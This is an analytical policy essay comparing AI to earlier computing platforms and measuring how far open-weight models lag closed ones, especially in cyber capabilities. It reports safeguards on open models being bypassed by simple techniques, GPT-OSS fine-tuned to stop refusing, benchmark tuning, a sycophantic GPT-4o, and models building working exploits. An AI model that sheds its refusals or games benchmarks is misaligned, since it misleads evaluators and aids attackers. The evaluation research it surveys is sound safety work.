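Outside developers still built many of the services people now use on their phones, including Uber and Instagram. But they needed Apple's approval, which Apple could withdraw. In August 2020 Apple removed the game Fortnite after its maker, Epic Games, added its own payment system to avoid Apple's commission. The game did not return to American iPhones until 2025.

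Review by the platform owner reduces harm from outsiders but does not eliminate it. In 2015, Chinese developers unknowingly put malicious code into their apps by using tampered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for writing apps. Infected apps, including a version of the messaging service WeChat, passed Apple's review. Apple removed them after outside researchers reported the malware.

James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm's review of Zittrain's later book, introduced in The Laboratorium's *Dr. Generative* (2010), describes the Apple II as the book's hero and the iPhone as its villain. The App Store's success complicates that story because it shows that outsiders can produce a great deal under a private gatekeeper. But it is hard to know how much Apple's control prevented, because there is no record of the apps that developers decided not to write because they feared rejection.

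### Social media

Facebook opened its site to outside developers in 2007. Zynga's game FarmVille became very popular there, but most of Facebook's influence came from features it designed itself, such as the News Feed, which selects and orders users' posts for each person.

The best-known harm from an outside builder was the Cambridge Analytica affair. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, made a personality quiz app that collected Facebook data about its users and their friends, up to 87 million people. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook's rules had allowed apps to collect data about users' friends, so both Kogan and Facebook could have prevented the harm.

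Other accusations concern the owner's own product. In October 2023 dozens of US states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, alleging that it had designed features such as endless scrolling and constant notifications to keep children on its services. Meta denies the allegations, and researchers disagree about how much harm social media does to teenagers. The states focused on design partly because Section 230 makes it hard to sue a platform over its users' posts.

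An AI company's own chatbot resembles this case more than it resembles the Apple II. For instance, OpenAI's excessively flattering version of GPT-4o involved no outside builder.

### When the owner takes over an outside product

Platform owners often adopt what outsiders have shown to be popular. After seeing the demand for Tattam's program, Microsoft included the same functions in later versions of Windows 95. It also bundled Internet Explorer with Windows and displaced Netscape's browser. In 2001 an American appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. Lotus, which had beaten VisiCalc, lost the spreadsheet market to Microsoft's Excel. Mac users call the practice "sherlocking", after a 2002 version of Apple's search tool Sherlock that closely resembled an independent program called Watson.

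O'Reilly sees this as a cycle that has run from mainframes to the internet, in which many inventors compete at first, then one wins and gradually closes its products to protect its position. His account fits the personal computer and the phone, though he has long championed open source.

Developers of closed AI models have a further advantage because they can study how customers use the models, whereas Apple could not see what its customers typed into VisiCalc. In Bresnahan's terms, this raises *k*, since the developer can learn which applications people want without guessing.

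When a platform absorbs an outside builder's idea, control passes to the platform's owner, but the idea still came from outside. Home internet access would have come later without people like Tattam, even though Microsoft eventually supplied it to far more people. Once the function was part of Windows, a government that wanted to change how most people connected could have dealt with Microsoft alone.

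### The Morris worm

Anyone who can add a useful program to an open platform can also add a harmful one. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a small program onto the internet. It copied itself from one computer to the next by guessing passwords or using a known security flaw. By morning it had slowed many machines almost to a halt. Estimates of the number affected run from 1,000 to 6,000, or about 2% to 10% of the 60,000 computers then connected.

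Zittrain explains that the worm could not have spread this way through CompuServe because subscribers' computers exchanged data with CompuServe but did not run programs from it. The company could also have scanned its traffic. AT&T had fixed a similar weakness in its phone network after people learned to get free long-distance calls by blowing a toy whistle into the handset. It stopped letting sounds on the line control the network. The internet could not do the same without giving up its main strength, its ability to carry programs as well as data.

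The people who ran the internet's protocols concluded that the worm was not their problem. Programmers at Berkeley, who wrote the software on the infected machines, coordinated repairs within a day or two, but each computer's administrator had to install them. Developers of open-weight models face the same difficulty when they find a flaw after release.

Morris was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. His program was not written to destroy anything, though Zittrain notes that it would have been trivial to make it delete files. Because the damage was repairable, the computing world could deal with it afterwards. That experience offers little guidance on harms that nobody could undo, such as the release of an engineered disease.

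### Where the analogy with AI breaks

Open-weight models resemble the Apple II, which Apple could not change at will after selling it, and closed models are closer to CompuServe. Zittrain describes the personal computer and its operating system as products rather than services. A closed model is a service, and its developer can change it at any time. Konwinski gives an example from 2026, when Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training rival systems, then reversed it after criticism.

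A model can also do much of an application's work itself. An Apple II needed a budgeting program before it could prepare a budget, but a general chatbot can draft a contract without legal software, so more of the value may come from whoever trained the model. Drew Breunig, a software developer whom O'Reilly quotes, argues that with each new version of the leading models, more behaviour depends on closed weights and less on instructions that outsiders can edit.

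Outside builders may still find plenty to do. Harvey's fine-tuning greatly improved Kimi K3 on its legal test tasks. O'Reilly also quotes the software engineer Addy Osmani, who says almost nobody he works with modifies weights but they rewrite the surrounding software "pretty constantly". Less of this work may last, though, if the next model can do it unaided.

AI also differs from the personal computer in cost. Zittrain describes the personal computer as an hourglass, with cheap, interchangeable hardware at the bottom, a narrow operating system in the middle and many applications on top. AI has many applications too, but its base is expensive. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. This does not stop people from building on models, just as Tattam did not need to write Windows, but it means that few companies can replace a supplier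 that closes its platform or stops publishing weights.

The difference that could matter most is that an AI model can help build its successor by writing code and running experiments. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but Apple's customers could buy the same machines that Apple's engineers used. An AI company can keep its strongest model to itself and use it to develop the next one, an advantage that none of the four platforms gave its owner. If this speeds up research enough, the company's lead could grow faster than outsiders can adapt what it releases.

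### Nuclear power

The four platforms are also a biased sample. People study them as platforms because outsiders built a lot on them, so almost any lesson drawn from them will favour openness. Zittrain himself, in *The End of the Generative Internet* (2009), calls the open computing that began with the Apple II an anomaly.

Nuclear power has a very different history, in which a few governments and large companies supplied the technology. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors, but only under a government licence. The suppliers had planned for the main civilian use, generating electricity, and there were no hobbyists to find other uses. The technology would do poorly on all of Zittrain's criteria except leverage.

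Nuclear technology had its largest effect on the political order through weapons, which a small number of state laboratories developed. Some serious harm also came from further downstream. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators disabled safety systems during a test of a reactor whose design was unstable at low power, so designers and operators both contributed to the accident. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India did this despite tight controls on the technology, but it needed the resources of a state.

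Nuclear power is also an extreme case, so it cannot show what happens to most technologies. AI has features of both histories. Training a frontier model requires the kind of spending and scarce equipment that keep nuclear technology in few hands, but copying the finished weights is nearly as cheap as copying VisiCalc.

### What the cases support

The evidence for the importance of outside builders is strongest for productive uses. Outsiders built most of the uses that made the personal computer, the web and the iPhone important, and Bresnahan's theory gives good reason to expect the same of other general technologies. It is reasonable to expect outsiders to find many of AI's best uses too, but with less confidence than the history alone would suggest, because models can do more of the work themselves than earlier platforms could.

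The history of earlier platforms gives stronger support for letting outsiders build than for giving them permissionless or irrevocable access. Outside developers made many successful products for the App Store even though Apple could refuse any of them.

Platform owners seem to have gained more money and control than outside builders, and they took over several of the outsiders' best ideas. This is moderate evidence that AI could concentrate power even if outsiders discover most of its uses.

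The record is mixed for frequent harms. Outsiders wrote the malware, but the main accusations against social media concern the platform owners' own designs. The computing cases offer almost no evidence about large-scale misuse or loss of control. One person's mistake let the Morris worm spread widely overnight, but the people affected could clean it up within days.

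## How long a new capability stays with those who reached it first

The companies that run closed models lose control over a capability once somebody publishes the weights of another model that has it. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 suggest that open-weight models match a closed model's new capability after about three to ten months, depending on the skill and the test.

### Measuring the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. GPT-5, for example, scores 150. Researchers can use the index to measure the gap between the best open-weight and closed models, either in points on a given day or in months since the closed models reached the open models' current score.

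Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was slightly above GPT-5, from August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Going by those scores, K2.6 matched the frontier just before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so K2.6 was five months behind on the day of its own release. The lag then grew by a day each day until a better open-weight model appeared.

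The scores are estimates, and K2.6's could plausibly lie anywhere from 148 to 159. For its May 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore redrew its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the draws. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. The 5% rule is lenient toward open models, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher.

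An earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of 3.5 months, which Epoch AI reported as about three. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the two studies do not show that the lag has grown. The lag also varied widely. In mid-2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was roughly level with the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

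Other measurements of the lag differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which the lag was about seven months.

### Cyber skills

Governments have measured the lag most carefully for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute published its first public estimate in July 2026. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models.

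AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks require a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest require ten or more years of it. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also ran the models ten times each on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in hacking. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because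 it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro 28 cents on short tasks that both always solved. Someone who needs only what the best models could do a few months ago can therefore make many more attempts for the same money.

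AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and far behind the leading US models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
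|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on building attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws, out of 41, on which the model gained full control | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of theirs. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network has no defenders watching it, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

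The testers could run only some of their usual evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so K3's overall cyber rating is based only on the Chrome test. Still, K3 is far behind the leaders for a model that ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's general tests that month. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to well-known benchmarks at some cost to its other abilities, a practice called "benchmaxxing". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the government results fit his suspicion.

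Later measurements point to a similar lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI's cyber index put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own service in October, four months after the closed model, and published the weights in November, five months after it. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held while the skills available to everyone have risen.

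### Why the estimates may be wrong

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or train it on the questions by accident, because the questions are on the internet. This appears to raise the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models lagged closed ones by roughly four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight whose questions are private. The lag is the time between a closed model and an open one first crossing the same score threshold, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

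Some of the private tests are only partly private, and OpenAI had access to material from one of them, which may have raised closed models' scores. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting firms, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. Both problems would make the lag look longer than it is, so eight to ten months may be an overestimate.

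Weak elicitation has the same effect. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by improving its instructions and tools. AISI did not tailor its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

Models that the public cannot use cause the opposite error. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, and it notes that leading labs do not always release their most capable ones. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders of important software. If a lab has used a model internally for three months before releasing it, its lead over everyone else is three months longer than the published figure.

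For ordinary builders, who compare open models with the closed models on sale, a reasonable estimate is that open models lag by four to seven months. The lag behind the labs' internal models is probably longer, perhaps eight months or more, though outsiders have little evidence about it.

### Do small budgets catch up?

The lag is short considering how much more computation the leaders use in training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times as large. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the index.

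Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, explain why spending more might buy a shrinking advantage. By "meek" models they mean those made or run on a small computing budget. They start from a measure called loss, which is high when a model is bad at predicting the next piece of text. For a well-designed training run using *C* calculations, earlier research suggests:

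loss = 1.7 + 1070 / *C*^0.155

No amount of computing removes the 1.7. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the rest by about 30%, so each further cut takes far more computing than the last.

In the model's next comparison, one developer spends $1,000 on training every year, while a leader starts at $1,000 and multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year) and better methods (worth another 2.8 times). Under the formula, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to about 0.09, even though the leader spends about $336 million that year and the other developer still spends $1,000.

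That result depends on whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in what a model can do. It may for a single exam question, but it may not for a long task, because errors compound. If one model gets each step right 90% of the time and another 80%, the first completes a 20-step task without error 12% of the time and the second about 1%. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, large developers also keep their advantage for longer when tasks require more steps. This fits AISI's finding of a longer lag on the 32-step network than on short tasks.

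Their evidence from real models is thin. They compared the best models overall with the best ones costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the gap on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, shrank quickly. But a frontier lab can sell a small, cheap model too, so this result is better evidence that users can get good AI cheaply than that outsiders can train it. They also compared small and large models, using size as a rough guide to training budget, but the results were inconclusive and the gap may even have been growing. Epoch AI's index does not show convergence either, since the average gap between open and closed models was 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026.

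The formula describes learning to predict a fixed body of human text, but developers now gain much of their progress by rewarding models for solving problems or by training them on data that other models produce. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusions hold for these methods. The theory is therefore a good reason to expect last year's abilities to become cheap, but a weaker reason to expect the leaders' advantage to disappear. Epoch AI's research already supports the first expectation. It found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

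### Distillation

Followers can also train their models on the output of the leaders' models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 along with a much smaller model, which it had made by further training Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers. The smaller model gained some of R1's ability to reason through problems without going through R1's training.

Distillation is known to work, but people disagree about how much Chinese developers have distilled American closed models and how much of their progress this explains. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

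The comparison of K2.5 with GPT-5 suggests that ordinary progress doesn't explain the whole difference between them. If better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, they would have cut it by a factor of about 1.6 in the months between the two models, but the estimated difference is a factor of eleven. Distillation could account for some of the rest, as could unusually good engineering, tuning to benchmarks, or an error in the estimate for GPT-5.

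Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, which should have slowed followers down if they needed to distil the best closed model. Yet *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 had a similarly strong ability to build complete software attacks only five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This is only a partial test, because followers could have learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made a comparable jump in AISI's tests and went on general sale in April. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes the model's gains to new post-training on the same base model. Those gains could still have come from distillation, since developers usually distil during post-training.

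How followers catch up affects how much control the labs have over the lag. If followers depend on distillation, a lab can hold them back by withholding its best model or by catching customers who collect answers in bulk. If followers mostly rely on their own research, those measures will gain the lab little time.

### If the leaders speed up

A stable lag in the past does not guarantee one in future, particularly if AI systems speed up research inside the labs. Suppose the leaders start moving *k* times as fast as before while the followers keep the old pace. If the lag was *L* months at the start, then after *t* months the distance between them, in months of progress at the old pace, is:

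*L* + (*k* − 1) × *t*

If followers start four months behind and leaders begin moving twice as fast, then over the next six months the leaders make twelve months of progress at the old pace while the followers make six. The gap grows from four months of old-pace progress to ten.

If the followers instead copy each of the leaders' advances, through distillation or published research, the lag stays at four months, but each of those months now contains twice as much progress.

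| After six months | Followers keep the old pace | Followers copy the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in months of old-pace progress | 10 | 8 |
| Age of the abilities that followers have | 5 months | 4 months |
| Wait until followers reach the leaders' present level | 10 months | 4 months |

Epoch AI and AISI measure the quantity in the middle row, which differs by only one month between the two cases, well within the error of any of the studies. A government planning ahead cares about the wait in the bottom row, which nobody can measure until it is over. A steady measured lag of four or five months could therefore hide a fast-growing lead for some time.

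The leaders seem to have sped up in 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch AI's index in April, nine points above GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by 11 November. That is a gain of 15 points in under seven months, about twice the earlier monthly rate. This comparison uses only a few models, and a point at the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of progress as a point lower down.

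So far, followers have kept up better than we would expect if they had continued at their old pace, and the evidence looks more like the case in which they copy the leaders. Raschka puts K3.1 Pro's lag at 93 days, which is shorter than most earlier estimates, and AISI found no widening of the gap in cyber skills.

### Good enough, or better than a rival

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on what people want the capability for. Some uses require only a certain level of ability, even if better models exist. A contract-drafting tool is useful once it drafts contracts well, and a fake voice can deceive a listener whether or not a better fake exists. A programmer who checks every line may be satisfied with last year's model. Once open-weight models reach the necessary level, anyone with the hardware can use them for these purposes, and later progress at the labs does not take that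 ability away.

Other effects depend on being more capable than a rival. A trading firm profits from predicting prices better than other firms, and an army gains from planning faster than its enemy. An open-weight model that matches the best closed model of six months ago gives neither an advantage over a rival using today's best closed model. If followers never catch up, they never get these effects, however capable their models become.

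Gundlach and colleagues exempt such settings from their argument, because a small difference in skill can decide who wins. In chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% in a single game and will very rarely lose a long match. They also cite research on board games suggesting that a player whose computing power grows exponentially can keep pulling away from competitors, although the returns may diminish again as play becomes nearly perfect.

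Of the classes of impact set out earlier, most frequent harms and many productive uses need only absolute ability, so they can start with a lab and soon become available to every builder. Concentration of power depends on relative ability, so it should stay with whoever leads, which may be several companies at once. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index on 23 October 2026.

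Whether a cyberattacker needs the newest model depends on the target. Breaking into a well-run bank requires beating defenders who may have newer models, but an attacker looking for any neglected network needs only a good enough model and can keep trying. K3 succeeded in one of ten runs on AISI's simulated network. If its true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

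### What a short lag means for defenders

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic used it to give trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 was released later, and in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but AISI also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro.

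Software makers often publish a fix in their source code before the updated program reaches users. During this delay, known as the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and attack people who do not have the update yet. Turning a fix into an attack used to take scarce expertise, but Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, on its own, had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent security fixes to the Firefox browser.

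By October an open-weight model could do similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for Firefox and up to 48 hours for each attempt. The model produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. No hosting company's safeguards stopped it, including Z.ai's own.

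The researchers had spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, much of it on preparing the tests, so $1,000 would not have been enough for a newcomer. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which has since fixed it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not find this reassuring, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They make no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

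Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" and cites a report that emergency response teams were overstretched. He sees this strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs.

Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to shorten the wait before users get them. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. The researchers' attacks each took less than two days to build, the fastest 12 hours.

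## What fine-tuning and added software can change in a model

Builders who have an open-weight model can get more out of it without waiting for its developer's next release. They can train it further on their own examples, put better software around it, or spend more computing on each problem. The gains are often large on particular tasks but small in general ability. Such changes therefore do not usually turn an ordinary model into a frontier one, and the months by which open models trail closed ones still matter.

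### Low-rank adaptation

Few builders could afford to fine-tune a large model if they had to adjust every weight in it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a method that doesn't require adjusting them all. Harvey later used it on Kimi K3.

A model stores its weights in grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns turns a list of 4,096 numbers into another list of the same length. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry in *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone, trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

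*W′* = *W* + *BA*

With a rank of 16, *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns and reduces the incoming list to 16 numbers. *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and expands those 16 numbers into a correction of 4,096 numbers. Together, *A* and *B* have 131,072 entries (2 × 4,096 × 16), under 1% of the 16,777,216 in *W*.

Training starts with every entry of *B* at zero, so at first the model behaves as it did before. The correction can then move the output in at most 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a trained model to one task needs very few directions, and their tests supported this. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two was enough where the full rank was 12,288. On GLUE, a set of language tests, they trained 0.3 million numbers for a model of 125 million weights and got an average score of 87.2, compared with 86.4 when the whole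 model was retrained.

At rank 4, and with corrections to only some of GPT-3's matrices, they made these savings:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| File the builder saves | 350 GB | 35 MB |
| Chip memory needed for training | 1.2 TB | 350 GB |
| Storage for 100 adapted versions | 35 TB | About 354 GB |

LoRA does not make the model cheaper to run, since the builder still needs machines that can hold all of it. But anyone who has those machines and the original weights can use someone else's modification by downloading a small file. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count of more than two million public models on the sharing site Hugging Face by 2025, with users increasingly publishing modified versions. Some users adapt models to a language or a profession, and others adapt image models to make deepfakes.

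People mostly fine-tune models whose weights are open. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they can inspect the customer's examples and refuse the job. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that most of the studies it reviewed that fine-tuned models or examined their internals required the weights. Researchers who used closed models almost always only prompted them.

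### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, study improvements that do not depend on a better base model. They divide them into three types:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computing when the model answers, for example by letting it reason for longer or try many times.
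- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow use.
- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers do not have, such as classified data or military hardware.

A model can perform better if it uses more computing during inference, when it produces its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Researchers also found a new way of using extra computing that let a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only four billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini.

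The simplest method is to have the model try again. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 5% chance on one attempt becomes 40% over ten attempts and more than 99% over a hundred. If *p* is zero, no number of attempts helps. A person or program must also be able to recognise a success. A program can check a mathematical proof, but a lawyer with a hundred draft contracts would have to read them all.

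Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep as an example of systems gain. This Google project gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it was the first agent of this kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Outside teams have since built similar systems. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for a hacking campaign. Anthropic could disrupt the campaign because the group was renting the model.

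Goemans and colleagues accept that most products built on frontier models don't extend what AI can do. They worry about the few that do, because scaffolds cost little compared with pre-training and people can freely share a method once they know it. They also expect the most elaborate scaffolds to add more to a strong model than to a weak one, so each new generation of models could widen the range of unexpected capabilities.

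Goemans and colleagues are least certain about asset gain. An intelligence agency might connect a model to a store of undisclosed software flaws, or a weapons laboratory might fine-tune one on its own records. Outsiders cannot measure the result, because only a handful of governments and companies hold such assets. Goemans and colleagues cite 2023 research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. That figure shows how much good data can add, but it is weak evidence about secret data. If a government does obtain a large gain this way, it is the downstream builder, and the lab that supplied the model may never learn what the model can now do.

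### What testing before release can miss

A lab tests a new model before release to decide what safeguards it needs. The tests show what the model can do with the lab's own scaffold, budget and data, in the time before launch. After launch, thousands of builders try other combinations for months or years. Goemans and colleagues conclude that testing before release may become "structurally inefficient" for finding a model's dangerous abilities.

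One proposal is to ask what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do at most. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, with its time limit and known cost, comes close to answering that question for one model and one target. Its proponents also want developers to retest models when outsiders find better techniques. Gains from using more computing at inference are the easiest to forecast, since researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computing and performance. Nobody has a comparable rule for gains from new scaffolds.

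Critics could reply that labs still hold the decisive position because the base model limits what any amount of software can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known agents, for example, ran on frontier or near-frontier models. Goemans and colleagues do not dispute that labs may keep control of the most advanced abilities, but they argue that more people can do dangerous things as the abilities available to everyone improve.

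Their answer holds for effects that need only a certain level of skill, but not for those that depend on outperforming a rival. Several of the examples come from companies that train their own models, including Google and DeepSeek. These examples clearly show that performance can rise after training, but they are weaker evidence that outside builders will raise it.

### OpenAI's attempt to make GPT-OSS dangerous

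*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed public test of what a determined builder could add to a model. In August 2025, when OpenAI released its open-weight model GPT-OSS, the researchers tried to make the larger version as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own post-training methods, which most real adversaries would not have.

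In biology, the researchers produced a version of the model that no longer refused requests and trained it to use a web browser. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of their four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. Most of the improvement came from browsing and from no longer refusing requests. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created extra training material for that skill.

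OpenAI rates a model "High" risk in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and it reported that its safety advisers concluded the same about the modified GPT-OSS.

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-OSS on 264 puzzles from security competitions. Its score on harder, professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 achieved anything on five simulated networks without hints. GPT-OSS did not try to use its browser 74% of the time. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, mishandling its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues were therefore not surprised that training in hacking made little difference, since GPT-OSS had already been trained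 extensively in general agent skills.

Extra computing did not help much either. Having many copies of the model vote on answers did not improve its results on two biology tests. Voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one. For the professional hacking puzzles, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network would probably attract attention long before then.

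The study has weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. The training sets were small and the scaffolds simple, so a better-equipped team might have got further. The study did not modify the rival open-weight models it used for comparison, which makes them look less capable than they could be. OpenAI also wanted to release the model. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method but did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

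### Worst-case testing since then

The hacking result soon became outdated because the base model was the limit. By July 2026 Kimi K3 had completed AISI's simulated network attack once, though the testers had given it no special training in hacking. The networks in the two studies differ, so the scores are not comparable, but K3 is clearly much better than GPT-OSS at planning and at persisting with a task. A builder who fine-tuned K3 or improved its scaffold would start with those stronger abilities.

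Repeated attempts also seem to achieve more than they did in OpenAI's study. AISI's 2026 study *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), found higher success rates with larger budgets. Testers who stop early will therefore underestimate what a model can do even without fine-tuning.

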